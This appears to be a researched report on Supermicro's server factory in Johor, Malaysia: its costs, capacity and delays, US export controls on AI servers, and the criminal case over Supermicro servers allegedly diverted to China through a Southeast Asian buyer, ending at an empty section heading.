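# Supermicro's server factory in Malaysia and the flow of AI servers through Southeast Asia

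## What does Supermicro make, and why did it choose Malaysia?

Super Micro Computer, Inc., or Supermicro, is an American company that designs and builds servers for data centres. It is based in San Jose, California, and has factories there, in Taiwan, in the Netherlands and, most recently, in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Most of its growth comes from AI servers, which are built around several graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips and used to train or run AI models. The United States restricts where these servers can go, and some of those sold into Southeast Asia have allegedly ended up in China. The Johor factory, the US criminal case over Supermicro servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, and the wider traffic in AI servers through Malaysia are separate matters.

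Supermicro's sales have grown more than fivefold in three years. The figures below for fiscal 2023 to 2025 come from its fiscal 2025 *Form 10-K*, the audited annual report that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The fiscal 2026 figures come from the unaudited results that Supermicro (2026) released in August. Its fiscal year ends on 30 June, so fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods.

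| Fiscal year | Net sales | Growth | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.1 billion | 37% | 18.0% |
| 2024 | $15.0 billion | 110% | 13.8% |
| 2025 | $22.0 billion | 47% | 11.1% |
| 2026 | $39.1 billion | 78% | 10.8% |

Sales then jumped again. They came to $19.9 billion from July to September 2026, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025, and the company now expects $72 billion to $82 billion for fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026).

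AI systems drove the growth in sales. In Supermicro's *SMCI Q2 2023 Earnings Call*, held in January 2023, finance chief David Weigand said AI and GPU systems made up a little over 20% of revenue. In Supermicro's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he put the share at more than 80% for January to March 2026 and about 60% for the following quarter, when some large projects were delayed. Four customers accounted for 55% of sales in fiscal 2025, and one accounted for 28% in fiscal 2026. Customers of that size can press for low prices, which helps explain why the margin shrank as sales rose.

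Supermicro designs much of what surrounds the chips in a server: circuit boards, chassis, power supplies, cooling equipment and management software. It buys the chips, chiefly from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. One supplier accounted for 64.4% of its purchases in fiscal 2025, up from 30.7% for the largest supplier two years earlier. Supermicro identifies this company only as "Supplier A", but Nvidia is by far the most likely, since its GPUs are the most expensive part of the servers responsible for the growth.

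### From chips to a tested rack

Supermicro's engineers, most of them in San Jose and Taiwan, design boards and chassis for AI servers to be ready when Nvidia, AMD or Intel releases a new chip. Contract manufacturers make the chassis and sub-assemblies. Ablecom Technology, a related party of Supermicro, coordinates the chassis work and warehouses many of the parts.

In the assembly plant, workers fit processors, GPUs, memory, drives and power supplies into the chassis, load the basic software and test the machine. In Nvidia's HGX design, eight GPUs arrive on one board, so the plant installs the board rather than individual GPUs. The industry calls a complete, tested server "level 10", or L10. At L11, technicians mount the servers in a rack (a cabinet that also holds network switches and power equipment), cable them together and test the rack as one unit. L12 extends the test to several racks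 running together with their software. In January 2023 Charles Liang, Supermicro's founder and chief executive, told analysts that the Californian and Taiwanese plants were ready to deliver all three levels in volume.

Heat makes the rack stage difficult. On the same call, Liang said new chips drew up to 400 watts for a central processor and 700 watts for a GPU. A server with two such processors and eight such GPUs needs up to 6.4 kilowatts for its chips alone, and six of these servers in a cabinet need about 38 kilowatts. In May 2023, on Supermicro's *SMCI Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, Liang described demand for racks of 40 and even 80 kilowatts. By August 2026, he said most of the company's production lines for liquid-cooled racks supported 250 kilowatts. Racks like these need piped liquid to cool them. A separate unit pumps the coolant and controls its temperature, manifolds distribute it, and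 metal plates on the chips carry it past them. A plant that tests such racks at full load needs a large electricity supply and its own coolant loops.

Supermicro's Form 10-K lists Malaysia, alongside San Jose, Taiwan and the Netherlands, as a place where the company assembles, tests and checks servers, which are the later stages of production. GPUs arrive in Malaysia as finished products and are shipped out inside larger ones. Supermicro does most of its research in San Jose and Taiwan, and San Jose still built the majority of its systems in fiscal 2025.

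### Lower costs and larger orders

Supermicro planned its Malaysian campus before the AI boom that now fills its factories. It incorporated its Malaysian subsidiary in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time of a call with analysts on 31 January 2023, it had broken ground, and Liang expected the campus to be ready in four to five quarters, which would have meant early 2024. When an analyst asked about large data-centre orders, Liang said the aim was to add capacity and cut costs so that Supermicro could serve bigger accounts "with reasonable profitability". Later in the call, he said the company was going to Malaysia for a "really lower cost operation".

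Supermicro still had spare capacity at the time. Liang said on that call that the US plant had 40% of its capacity free and the Taiwanese plant 50%, enough for one to two years of growth. The company invested in Malaysia because it expected more orders later, and orders with thinner margins.

On 2 May 2023 Supermicro again emphasized cost when discussing Malaysia. Liang said that Malaysia and Taiwan would help improve the company's cost structure, and Weigand told an analyst that new manufacturing sites would help raise gross margin. The *SMCI Q4 2023 Earnings Call* on 8 August gave more attention to capacity. Liang said that the American and Taiwanese plants could support at least $15 billion of yearly revenue, and that Malaysia would add to this in 2024 by "serving scale builds on a reduced cost structure", meaning large orders at lower cost. Weigand expected the site to open in 12 to 15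 months and eventually to double capacity. The expected opening had moved from early 2024 to late 2024 within seven months.

Cheaper production could save Supermicro less than the emphasis on cost suggests. The company reported that overhead, which includes factory labour, rose by $67.9 million in fiscal 2025, or 28.6%. That implies total overhead of about $305 million, under 2% of the $19.5 billion that its goods cost to make. Nearly all the rest was components, materials and contract manufacturing, and a GPU costs about the same wherever the server is assembled. Halving overhead at every plant would have saved about 0.7% of sales. That is worthwhile for a company with a gross margin of 11%, but a Malaysian plant would deliver only some of that saving because it would build only part of Supermicro's output.

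The move was also cheap. In January 2023 Weigand tentatively planned to spend $26 million on Malaysia by the end of that year, with more to follow over several years. Server assembly ties up more money in stock than in buildings. In June 2026 Supermicro held $12.9 billion of inventory and $0.6 billion of property, plant and equipment, so it can open a factory in another country without risking much on the building.

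The revenue argument is harder to judge. Supermicro passed its long-standing target of $20 billion in annual sales in fiscal 2025, when the Malaysian plant was only starting up. More expensive GPUs raise revenue without requiring more factory space, so the dollar figures from 2023 were a poor measure of how many racks the company would need to build.

Supermicro later cited geography as well, writing in the Form 10-K that its worldwide plants shorten delivery times in every region and that the Malaysian expansion lets it serve customers more efficiently. By then, Asian sales had grown from $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $5.5 billion in fiscal 2025, a quarter of the total, with Thailand and Japan among the markets the company singled out. But in April to June 2026, Asian sales were half what they had been a year earlier and made up 11% of revenue. If Asian sales stay that low, the Malaysian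 plant will depend more on orders from other continents or on work moved from other Supermicro sites.

### A ten-year tax exemption

Tax is another attraction, though neither executive gave it as a reason for choosing Malaysia on the three calls in 2023. The Malaysian subsidiary began operating in July 2025, the first month of fiscal 2026. Its ten-year exemption from Malaysian income tax under a government incentive programme started at the same time.

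The exemption may be worth less than it appears. Since January 2025, Malaysia has applied the global minimum tax agreed through the OECD. Under this tax, a large multinational whose effective tax rate in a country is below 15% can owe a top-up tax on the difference. Supermicro said in the Form 10-K that it was still waiting for guidance on how the exemption and the minimum tax would interact.

Much of the benefit hangs on the answer. The group's overall tax rate in fiscal 2026 was 19.9%. Compared with that rate, a full exemption would save about $20 million on every $100 million of Malaysian profit, while a full top-up to 15% would cut the saving to about $5 million. (Allowances for local wages and equipment could reduce the top-up, and US tax on foreign profits could reduce the saving.)

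### Why Johor suits server makers

On the 2023 calls, Liang and Weigand mentioned Malaysia but not Johor, and gave no reason for picking one state over another, but Johor has clear advantages. Singapore, one of Asia's main data-centre hubs, is short of land and power, and its government paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Operators went across the strait to Johor, where they could find large sites and grid connections within a short drive of Singapore's networks, banks and port. A server plant needs the same things on a smaller scale, above all electricity for testing. In Johor it is also close to customers, which matters because a server cabinet can weigh more than a tonne.

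Part of the server supply chain was already in Johor as well. Two Taiwanese companies have plants in Senai, the district around Johor's airport: Wiwynn, a server maker that Supermicro counts among its main competitors, and Chenbro, which makes server chassis. Their presence means the area has workers who know the trade and freight agents used to handling costly electronics. It doesn't show that either company supplies Supermicro's plant.

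### US rules follow the chip

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the US controls on chips and computers. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, including Hong Kong. Supermicro told investors that the rule covered its servers built around Nvidia's A100 and H100, which were then the standard GPUs for AI.

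Since a revision took effect in November 2023, the main test has been a performance score. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. A lower threshold applies to chips with high performance for their area.

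Assembling the server abroad does not take it outside these rules. Nvidia's GPUs mostly come from factories in Taiwan in the first place, and US law reaches them there through the "foreign direct product rule", which covers goods that foreign plants make with specified American technology, software or equipment. A server with a controlled chip inside is itself a controlled product. A company that builds one in Johor and ships it to China therefore needs a US licence, just as it would if it shipped from San Jose. (Malaysia has a permit rule of its own for such shipments.)

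Malaysia was not among the countries for which the 2022 and 2023 rules required a licence for every controlled chip, so a seller could generally send an AI server to a Malaysian company for use there without one. Under the 2023 revision, the requirement also depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group. A seller who knows that the server will go on to China needs the licence for China, regardless of the address on the order.

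For a few months it looked as though Malaysia would lose this treatment. In January 2025 the US government introduced a worldwide authorisation requirement and limited how many advanced chips each buyer and country could receive. In May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing such rules and had stopped enforcing parts of the January rules. By August 2025 the promised replacement had not appeared, and Supermicro warned that it might yet need licences for customers in Southeast Asia.

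Under the rules that August, the same server needed a licence to go to a data centre in Shenzhen but usually not to one in Johor. The requirement depended on the end user, the party that operates the machine, and the seller often knows who that is only from what the buyer writes on a form.

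## What has been built in Johor, and how much can it produce?

Supermicro has built a factory on its own land at Senai, in Johor. The first shipments were reported in May 2025, more than a year after the company originally expected to open the plant. The plant's size is well documented, but its output is not, because the capacity figures Supermicro gave between 2023 and 2026 cover all its factories together.

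### The site at Senai

On 30 June 2025, Supermicro owned about 590,000 square feet (55,000 square metres) of dormitory, office and manufacturing space in Malaysia, on 30 acres (12 hectares) of land, according to its Form 10-K. It had pledged this site and its Taiwanese factory as security for loans, of which $28.8 million was still outstanding. The company didn't break the floor space down by use, so the factory floor could be much smaller than the total. Malaysian electronics manufacturers often house migrant workers in dormitories, which a Californian plant would not need. The form's property section also leaves out who sold the land, who built the plant and how many people work there.

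The site has room for more buildings. It has about 20,000 square feet of floor per acre, compared with 141,000 at Supermicro's factory in Taoyuan, Taiwan. At Taoyuan's density, the Johor land could hold 4.2 million square feet, nearly as much as the whole company occupied in June 2025. Supermicro is unlikely to build that much, since roads, cooling equipment and electrical substations need land too. The San Jose complex that Supermicro (2026) announced in April is about as dense as the Johor site, with 714,000 square feet on 32.8 acres. David Weigand forecast that Malaysia would eventually double the company's capacity. The existing buildings look too small for that, but the spare land could hold more.

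Supermicro's *Production Operator* (2026), a job notice posted in July, advertises work in Senai gathering components into kits and then assembling, testing and packing servers. Applicants need a high-school education and basic English and Malay. The duties match the "level 10" stage. The notice doesn't mention mounting servers in racks, but other staff may do that.

Some of the work in Johor concerns an earlier stage of production, circuit-board assembly, in which machines fix chips and other parts to bare boards. Supermicro's *Production Engineer* (2025), a job notice posted in June of that year, describes a role helping a contract manufacturer solve problems at this stage. So Supermicro's engineers in Senai also support an outside company that makes boards, which the notice doesn't name.

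### More than a year late

Supermicro said in May 2023 that the campus would be online soon, but by that August it had delayed the opening from early to late 2024. In August 2024, it promised to start production that November. The first reported shipments came in May 2025, six months after the promised start and 13 to 16 months after the early 2024 date that Liang had first given.

Supermicro's accounts also point to a slow start. Its *Note 15. Segment Reporting* (2025), part of the Form 10-K, lists $21.7 million of property and equipment in Malaysia in June 2024, after depreciation. Weigand had tentatively planned to spend $26 million there by the end of 2023. A factory that has not opened loses little value to depreciation, so Supermicro had probably still spent less than $26 million by the middle of 2024.

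The value of Supermicro's property and equipment in Malaysia nearly tripled in the year to June 2025, reaching $61.2 million. Malaysia accounted for 44% of the company-wide increase. Most of the growth in Malaysia came before the plant shipped anything. OpenCapital, a financial-data site, lists $59.5 million for the end of March 2025, by which time about 96% of the year's increase had taken place. This is consistent with Supermicro finishing and equipping the plant over the winter, but it doesn't establish an exact completion date, because companies also count unfinished construction as property.

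It is unclear when regular production began. Supermicro said in the Form 10-K that it had added the Malaysian facility by the end of June 2025, but that its Malaysian subsidiary began operations in July. The May shipments may have been trial production, or the July date may reflect the terms of the tax exemption that began at the same time. Either way, the plant contributed little to sales in the fiscal year that ended in June. In one passage of the Form 10-K, Supermicro still listed only the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands as places where it made its products.

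Production was still building up more than a year later. In the *SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in November 2025, Supermicro's management listed Malaysia among the sites coming online. In a letter about its fiscal 2026 plans, the company said it was increasing production in Malaysia and expected further increases throughout 2026. In August 2026, Liang told analysts that the plants in Taiwan, Malaysia and the Netherlands were all "ramping strongly".

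### Did Supermicro stop work and lose a local customer?

In November 2024, when production was due to begin, a press report said that Supermicro had suspended its expansion in Malaysia. It also said that YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate developing AI data centres at Kulai, near Senai, had moved its order from Supermicro to Wiwynn.

Both claims were plausible at the time. Supermicro's auditor, Ernst & Young, had resigned in October 2024, and the company filed its annual report for fiscal 2024 late, on 25 February 2025, about six months behind the previous year's schedule. Customers had reason to worry about placing large orders with a supplier in that position, and a company with uncertain access to finance had reason to hold back on building.

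Wiwynn was also a convenient alternative supplier for YTL because it had a factory in Johor. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the government's investment-promotion agency, reported in *Wiwynn Kickstarts Its Phase II Server Plant In Johor, Malaysia* (2022) that Wiwynn had begun the second phase of a plant there for server circuit boards. That was in June 2022, before Supermicro had incorporated its Malaysian subsidiary.

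Supermicro's accounts suggest that construction did not stop for long, because its Malaysian property and equipment grew by $37.8 million between June 2024 and March 2025. The accounts would not show a pause of a few weeks, or a decision to finish the first buildings and postpone later ones. Such a postponement would also fit the word "expansion".

Supermicro doesn't publish sales by named customer, so its accounts can't be used to check the claim about YTL. Losing the order would have hurt the company's sales in Malaysia, but not necessarily the Johor factory. The factory was not yet shipping, so any servers that YTL needed quickly would have had to come from San Jose or Taiwan.

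### Racks per month

In November 2023, Supermicro announced a worldwide capacity of 5,000 racks per month. That figure included Malaysia, but the first reported shipments from the plant there came about 18 months later, so at least part of the 5,000 was planned capacity.

| Date | Worldwide capacity, in racks per month | Malaysian plant |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 5,000, counting Malaysia | Not yet producing |
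| 2024 | Reported target of 10,000 | Not yet producing |
| November 2025 | "On track" for 6,000 by June 2026, including 3,000 liquid-cooled | Coming online |
| August 2026 | "On track" to exceed 6,000, including more than 3,000 liquid-cooled | Increasing production |

None of these figures is for Malaysia alone. The 10,000 racks a month reported in 2024 makes much more sense as a target for the whole company than for the Malaysian plant. It is twice the 5,000 that Supermicro claimed worldwide in 2023, which is unlikely for a single plant but fits Weigand's remark about doubling capacity. Two years later, Supermicro was still working towards a little over 6,000 from all its factories.

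The 6,000 target also seems to have slipped. In November 2025, management expected to reach it by the end of June 2026. Six weeks after that deadline, Liang still said the company was on track to exceed 6,000. He may have meant that Supermicro had reached that number and was about to pass it, but he didn't say so.

Even after Supermicro reaches a given capacity, that figure is a poor guide to how many racks it ships. If an AI server with eight GPUs sells for $300,000, which is low for recent models, a rack of six sells for $1.8 million. If all of Supermicro's $39.1 billion of sales in fiscal 2026 had come from such racks, it would have shipped about 1,800 a month. It aimed to be able to build 3,000 liquid-cooled racks a month by the end of that year. More expensive racks would make the estimate lower, while racks of ordinary servers are much cheaper, so the total number shipped could be higher.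 Capacity is the most that the factories could build, and delays in customers' data centres or shortages of GPUs can keep shipments far below it.

Supermicro's sales have also grown faster than its rack capacity as GPUs have become more expensive. Its capacity target for 2026 is only about a fifth higher than the capacity it stated in November 2023, while its annual sales more than doubled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026.

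### How much of the output comes from Johor?

There is no output figure for the plant itself, and its share of the company's floor space or property may not be a reliable guide to its output. Both shares were about an eighth in June 2025. The table combines the floor areas in the Form 10-K with the property values in Note 15.

| Location | Floor space (square feet) | Share | Property and equipment | Share |
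|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.52 million | 54% | $313.7 million | 62% |
| Taiwan | 1.20 million | 26% | $104.4 million | 21% |
| Malaysia | 0.59 million | 13% | $61.2 million | 12% |
| Netherlands and elsewhere | 0.39 million | 8% | $25.1 million | 5% |

The close match between the two Malaysian shares is mostly a coincidence. Property and equipment excludes buildings that Supermicro leases, and it leases a lot of space in the United States (valued at $279.5 million) and nearly all of its space in the Netherlands ($10.4 million). Adding those leases to the total cuts Malaysia's share from 12% to about 8%, without changing how much the plant can make. Depreciation also lowers the book value of older factories, which may work as well as ever, while a new plant is recorded at close to what it cost.

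Floor space is also a flawed measure of output. The total includes offices, research laboratories, warehouses and the dormitories in Johor, and an empty hall counts the same as a busy production line. If output had been proportional to floor space in fiscal 2025, Malaysia would have produced about $2.8 billion of that year's $22.0 billion in sales, but the plant had been shipping for two months at most.

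The shares are also out of date. Supermicro's new San Jose complex is larger than all its buildings in Johor and brought the company's space in the San Francisco Bay Area to nearly 4 million square feet. If the other sites stayed the same size, Malaysia's share of floor space has fallen to just under a tenth. Its share of property could have risen or fallen. Supermicro spent $162 million on property and equipment worldwide in fiscal 2026, so the Malaysian total can't have risen much above $220 million even if all the money went there, and the company was expanding in several other places.

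Applying the June 2025 shares to 6,000 racks a month would give Johor about 460 to 750 racks, depending on whether its share is measured by property (including leases) or by floor space. The plant could easily fall outside that range, because it may mainly assemble single servers and leave the racks to other sites, or it may specialise in large orders and build more racks than its size suggests.

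Electricity would be a better guide to capacity, at least for AI racks. On the November 2025 call, management said the company had 52 megawatts of power capacity in place, apparently across all its factories. That could run 208 racks of 250 kilowatts at once. If each rack were tested at full power for two days, the factories could test 15 batches a month, or about 3,100 racks. That is close to the 3,000 liquid-cooled racks Supermicro was aiming for, although the two days are an assumption and many racks draw less power.

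On the same assumptions, each megawatt at Senai would let Supermicro test about 60 of these racks a month, so a plant with 5 megawatts could test 300 and one with 15 could test 900, whatever the floor space. On the call, Supermicro did not say how much of the 52 megawatts is at each site. Knowing the size of Senai's grid connection, and how much of it serves the test area, would narrow the estimate more than any published figure.

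Sales figures for Malaysia don't show the factory's output either. OpenCapital lists $1.12 billion of Supermicro sales to Malaysia from July to September 2025, five times as much as a year earlier and more than a fifth of the company's total for the quarter. The rise came just as the factory was starting up, but Supermicro assigns sales to the country it ships the goods to, not the country where it builds them. The Malaysian figure would therefore include a server built in San Jose for a data centre in Johor, but not one built in Senai for a customer in Japan.

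## How did Supermicro servers sold to Southeast Asia allegedly reach China?

US prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought Supermicro's AI servers in its own name and passed them on to customers in China. On 19 March 2026 they unsealed an indictment in Manhattan against three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

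### From the order to the final delivery

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two allegedly told executives at the Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repackage them and send them to China.

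Sending the servers to China required a US licence, which prosecutors say neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had. The sale therefore depended on who Supermicro thought would use them, and the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

Besides helping with paperwork, an insider could help get an order approved. The latest GPUs were scarce, and Supermicro had to approve each customer's allocation internally. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 among the chips involved. A broker would have struggled to get thousands of these chips without someone at the manufacturer to support the order.

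### How much went to China?

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. News reports often treat this total as the amount diverted. For example, Scannell reported for CNN that the three men were charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

In the prosecutors' announcement, however, $2.5 billion is the total that Company-1 bought. The only figure it gives for servers that reached China is at least $510 million, for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors clearly think the full amount is larger, since they also refer to "massive quantities" of diverted servers, but they give no total.

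At $300,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers containing 13,600 GPUs, and $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers. The true numbers are probably lower, because servers with newer chips cost more.

The alleged shipments that spring were large even for Supermicro, whose worldwide sales averaged about $420 million a week in fiscal 2025. If the period lasted three weeks, the diverted servers were worth about 40% of what the company sold in an average three weeks. (Company-1 may have bought some of them earlier.)

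The worldwide chip rule that the US government introduced in January 2025 may explain the hurry. Its main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May, so buyers in Southeast Asia had good reason to take delivery before then, at least until news broke on 7 May that the Commerce Department planned to drop the rule. Prosecutors did not offer this explanation in their announcement.

### Why didn't the inspections stop it?

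As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's summary. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped arrange a "friendly" auditor. The defendants and their associates also allegedly produced false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

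Prosecutors say inspectors who visited the warehouses saw non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of these dummies after Company-1 had already sent the real servers to China. Supermicro carried out one audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department made its own check that December. Prosecutors say some of the same dummies were on display both times.

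If this is true, the inspectors asked the right question but relied on evidence the buyer could prepare in advance. Counting boxes in a warehouse doesn't establish that the servers inside work, or that anyone is using them. The warehouse was itself a warning sign, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them has little reason to leave them in storage.

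Both inspections also came too late to stop that spring's shipments. An inspector who recognised the dummies in August could have prevented further sales, but not recovered servers that had left three months earlier. The holds on shipments were a better opportunity to intervene, because Supermicro still had the machines.

### One guilty plea and a trial in March 2027

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States and to defraud the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The export-control conspiracy carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, and the other two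 conspiracies carry a maximum of five years each. In March, prosecutors had announced only these three counts against each man, so they must have added the fourth against Sun later.

The plea is the best public evidence that the scheme was real, but it is much weaker evidence of Liaw's part in it. American jurors can't normally treat one defendant's plea as proof of another's guilt, so prosecutors will need witnesses, records or messages. They may have plenty of messages, since in March they described encrypted conversations among the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives about how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

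Sun could also be a witness. His sentencing is set for September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. American courts often wait until after a trial to sentence a defendant who has agreed to testify, though neither Constantin nor AsiaOne reported such an agreement.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Police arrested him in California on the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, and a court released him on bail. He resigned from Supermicro's board the next day. His lawyer, Guy Petrillo, told Fortune (2026) that Liaw looked forward to "clearing his good name". *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer* (Gerut, 2026) reported in November that the trial had moved to March 2027.

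Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, was at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and Constantin reported in October that Chang had not yet appeared in court. If he is in Taiwan, he may never appear, because Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States.

### Supermicro says it was deceived

Supermicro maintains that it was a victim. A week after the arrests, *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* said that "elaborate schemes" had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Supermicro cut its ties with the three men and promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer. On 7 April, it confirmed that its independent directors were investigating with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in forensic accountants from AlixPartners.

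The directors finished their investigation in August, and Supermicro (2026) announced that they had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. This is good news for Liang, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. But the finding covers only current management, so it excludes Liaw, who was both a senior executive and a director while Company-1 was buying servers.

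The investigators did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties or places. This doesn't address the allegation that the servers reached China indirectly, through a buyer with no declared connection to the country. The investigators reviewed only the sales covered by the indictment and those to "a selection" of other customers for restricted products. Supermicro did not disclose how many customers were selected, so it is hard to know how likely the review was to find another buyer like Company-1.

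Supermicro also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct, but did not accuse them of taking part in the diversion. The board adopted all the directors' recommendations for improving export compliance, but the company's announcement did not list them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Supermicro has dealt with the main weakness that prosecutors alleged, which is that a senior salesman could pressure the staff who were supposed to check his sales.

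In 2024, the year its auditor resigned, a board-led investigation found no evidence that Supermicro had evaded export controls. National Law Review contrasted the company's confidence then with its position in 2026, when it did not dispute that the alleged conduct may have taken place and blamed individuals who had got around its controls. Company-1 allegedly began buying in 2024, so either the investigators missed the scheme or it grew after they had finished.

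US prosecutors can charge a company over crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, so blaming individual employees doesn't fully protect it. Jay Clayton, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues", and those sales were Supermicro's. The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties for illegal exports without proving that the exporter knew about them. But the alleged holds and audits are evidence that Supermicro's compliance staff tried to prevent diversion, and prosecutors say the defendants set out to deceive those staff.

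In 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to exporting motherboards to Iran without a licence and paid a $150,000 fine. That case was far smaller, but the company itself was the defendant.

### Charges in Taiwan and a complaint from Singapore

In a separate case, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, Gerut reported in November. The defendants allegedly used forged records of data-centre inspections to get the servers cleared for shipment. Seventy-four servers reached China, and customs officers intercepted the rest.

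The nine include two former Supermicro employees and a former Nvidia employee, all of whom worked in Taiwan. They face charges of forging documents and breach of trust, or betraying their employers' interests. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting the technology site Ars Technica, described the Nvidia employee as a senior manager.

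Supermicro responded much as it had in the American case. It suspended the employees and said that any misconduct was theirs, according to *Supermicro: We are cooperating with Taiwan, not under investigation* (Chen, 2026), published in early July.

The Taiwanese case is much smaller, though it involves newer chips. At $300,000 each, the 74 servers would be worth about $22 million, and even at twice that price they would be worth less than a tenth of the $510 million in the American case. Suppliers inspect a buyer's data centre to make sure that the servers have somewhere to go, and in both cases the defendants allegedly faked evidence for those checks. The Taiwanese case also suggests that a second supplier's checks may not help much if one of its employees is involved too.

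On 12 November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs announced investigations into Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, and said that Supermicro had given the authorities only "limited cooperation" when they asked for information. The ministry had first raised this with US officials in July 2025, eight months before the American indictment. Supermicro told Gerut that it had responded to every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been a customer.

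That denial leaves open whether Megaspeed or related companies got Supermicro servers from someone else. Prosecutors in Manhattan are reportedly examining whether businesses linked to a former Megaspeed executive helped smuggle such servers into China, but they have not announced charges. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). These accounts do not identify Megaspeed as Company-1.

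### $2.4 billion of sales to Thailand

Thailand accounted for 10.9% of Supermicro's revenue in fiscal 2025, or about $2.4 billion. It was the only country other than the United States to reach 10%, the threshold for a separate figure in Supermicro's annual report. Thailand was below that threshold a year earlier, so sales there were less than $1.5 billion and then rose by at least $900 million in a year.

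This $2.4 billion Thai figure covers July 2024 to June 2025, while the $2.5 billion that Company-1 allegedly spent was spread over 2024 and 2025, so the two sums are not directly comparable. If Company-1 bought at a steady rate, it spent about $1.25 billion a year, or just under 6% of Supermicro's fiscal 2025 sales. It could therefore have taken delivery in another country without pushing that country over the 10% threshold.

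Supermicro assigns sales to the country it ships to, which makes the $2.4 billion figure even less useful for tracing diversion. A server that went from San Jose through Supermicro's Taiwanese facilities to a buyer in Thailand would count as Thai revenue, because moving goods between a company's own sites is not a sale. It would still count as Thai revenue if the buyer sent it to China a week later, so the figure doesn't show how many servers stayed in Thailand.

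The sales to Company-1 could also be genuine in accounting terms, because Supermicro delivered servers and received payment, even if the buyer lied about where the servers were going. This may be why the directors' investigation found no reason to distrust the company's accounts.

Prosecutors did not name Company-1 or its country when they announced the charges. Constantin calls it "a Southeast Asian company" and Gerut calls it a front company, but neither names it. The Thai sales figure isn't enough to identify the company.

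### Is the Johor factory part of either case?

None of the charges that prosecutors or reporters have described involves Supermicro's factory in Johor. Malaysia does not appear in the US Attorney's Office's announcement, and the only Supermicro facilities outside the United States on the alleged route are in Taiwan. The factory is also absent from Gerut's account of the Taiwanese indictment.

The dates also make the Malaysian factory an unlikely source for most of the servers in the American case. Company-1 began buying in 2024, and the first reported shipments from Johor came in May 2025. Prosecutors say that the $510 million worth of servers diverted that spring had been assembled by Supermicro in the United States.

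They are less specific about the rest of the $2.5 billion, saying only that "many" of those servers were assembled in the United States. Some of the others could in principle have come from Johor in the second half of 2025, when the plant was starting up. Taiwan is a likelier source, since Supermicro had a much larger factory there and was already sending Company-1's orders through the island. Gerut doesn't report where Supermicro assembled the 130 servers in the Taiwanese case.

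Company-1 could still be based in Malaysia, or have stored servers there, without any connection to the factory. Prosecutors have not said which Southeast Asian country its warehouses were in.

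## How many AI servers pass through Malaysia to China, and does a local factory change the risk?

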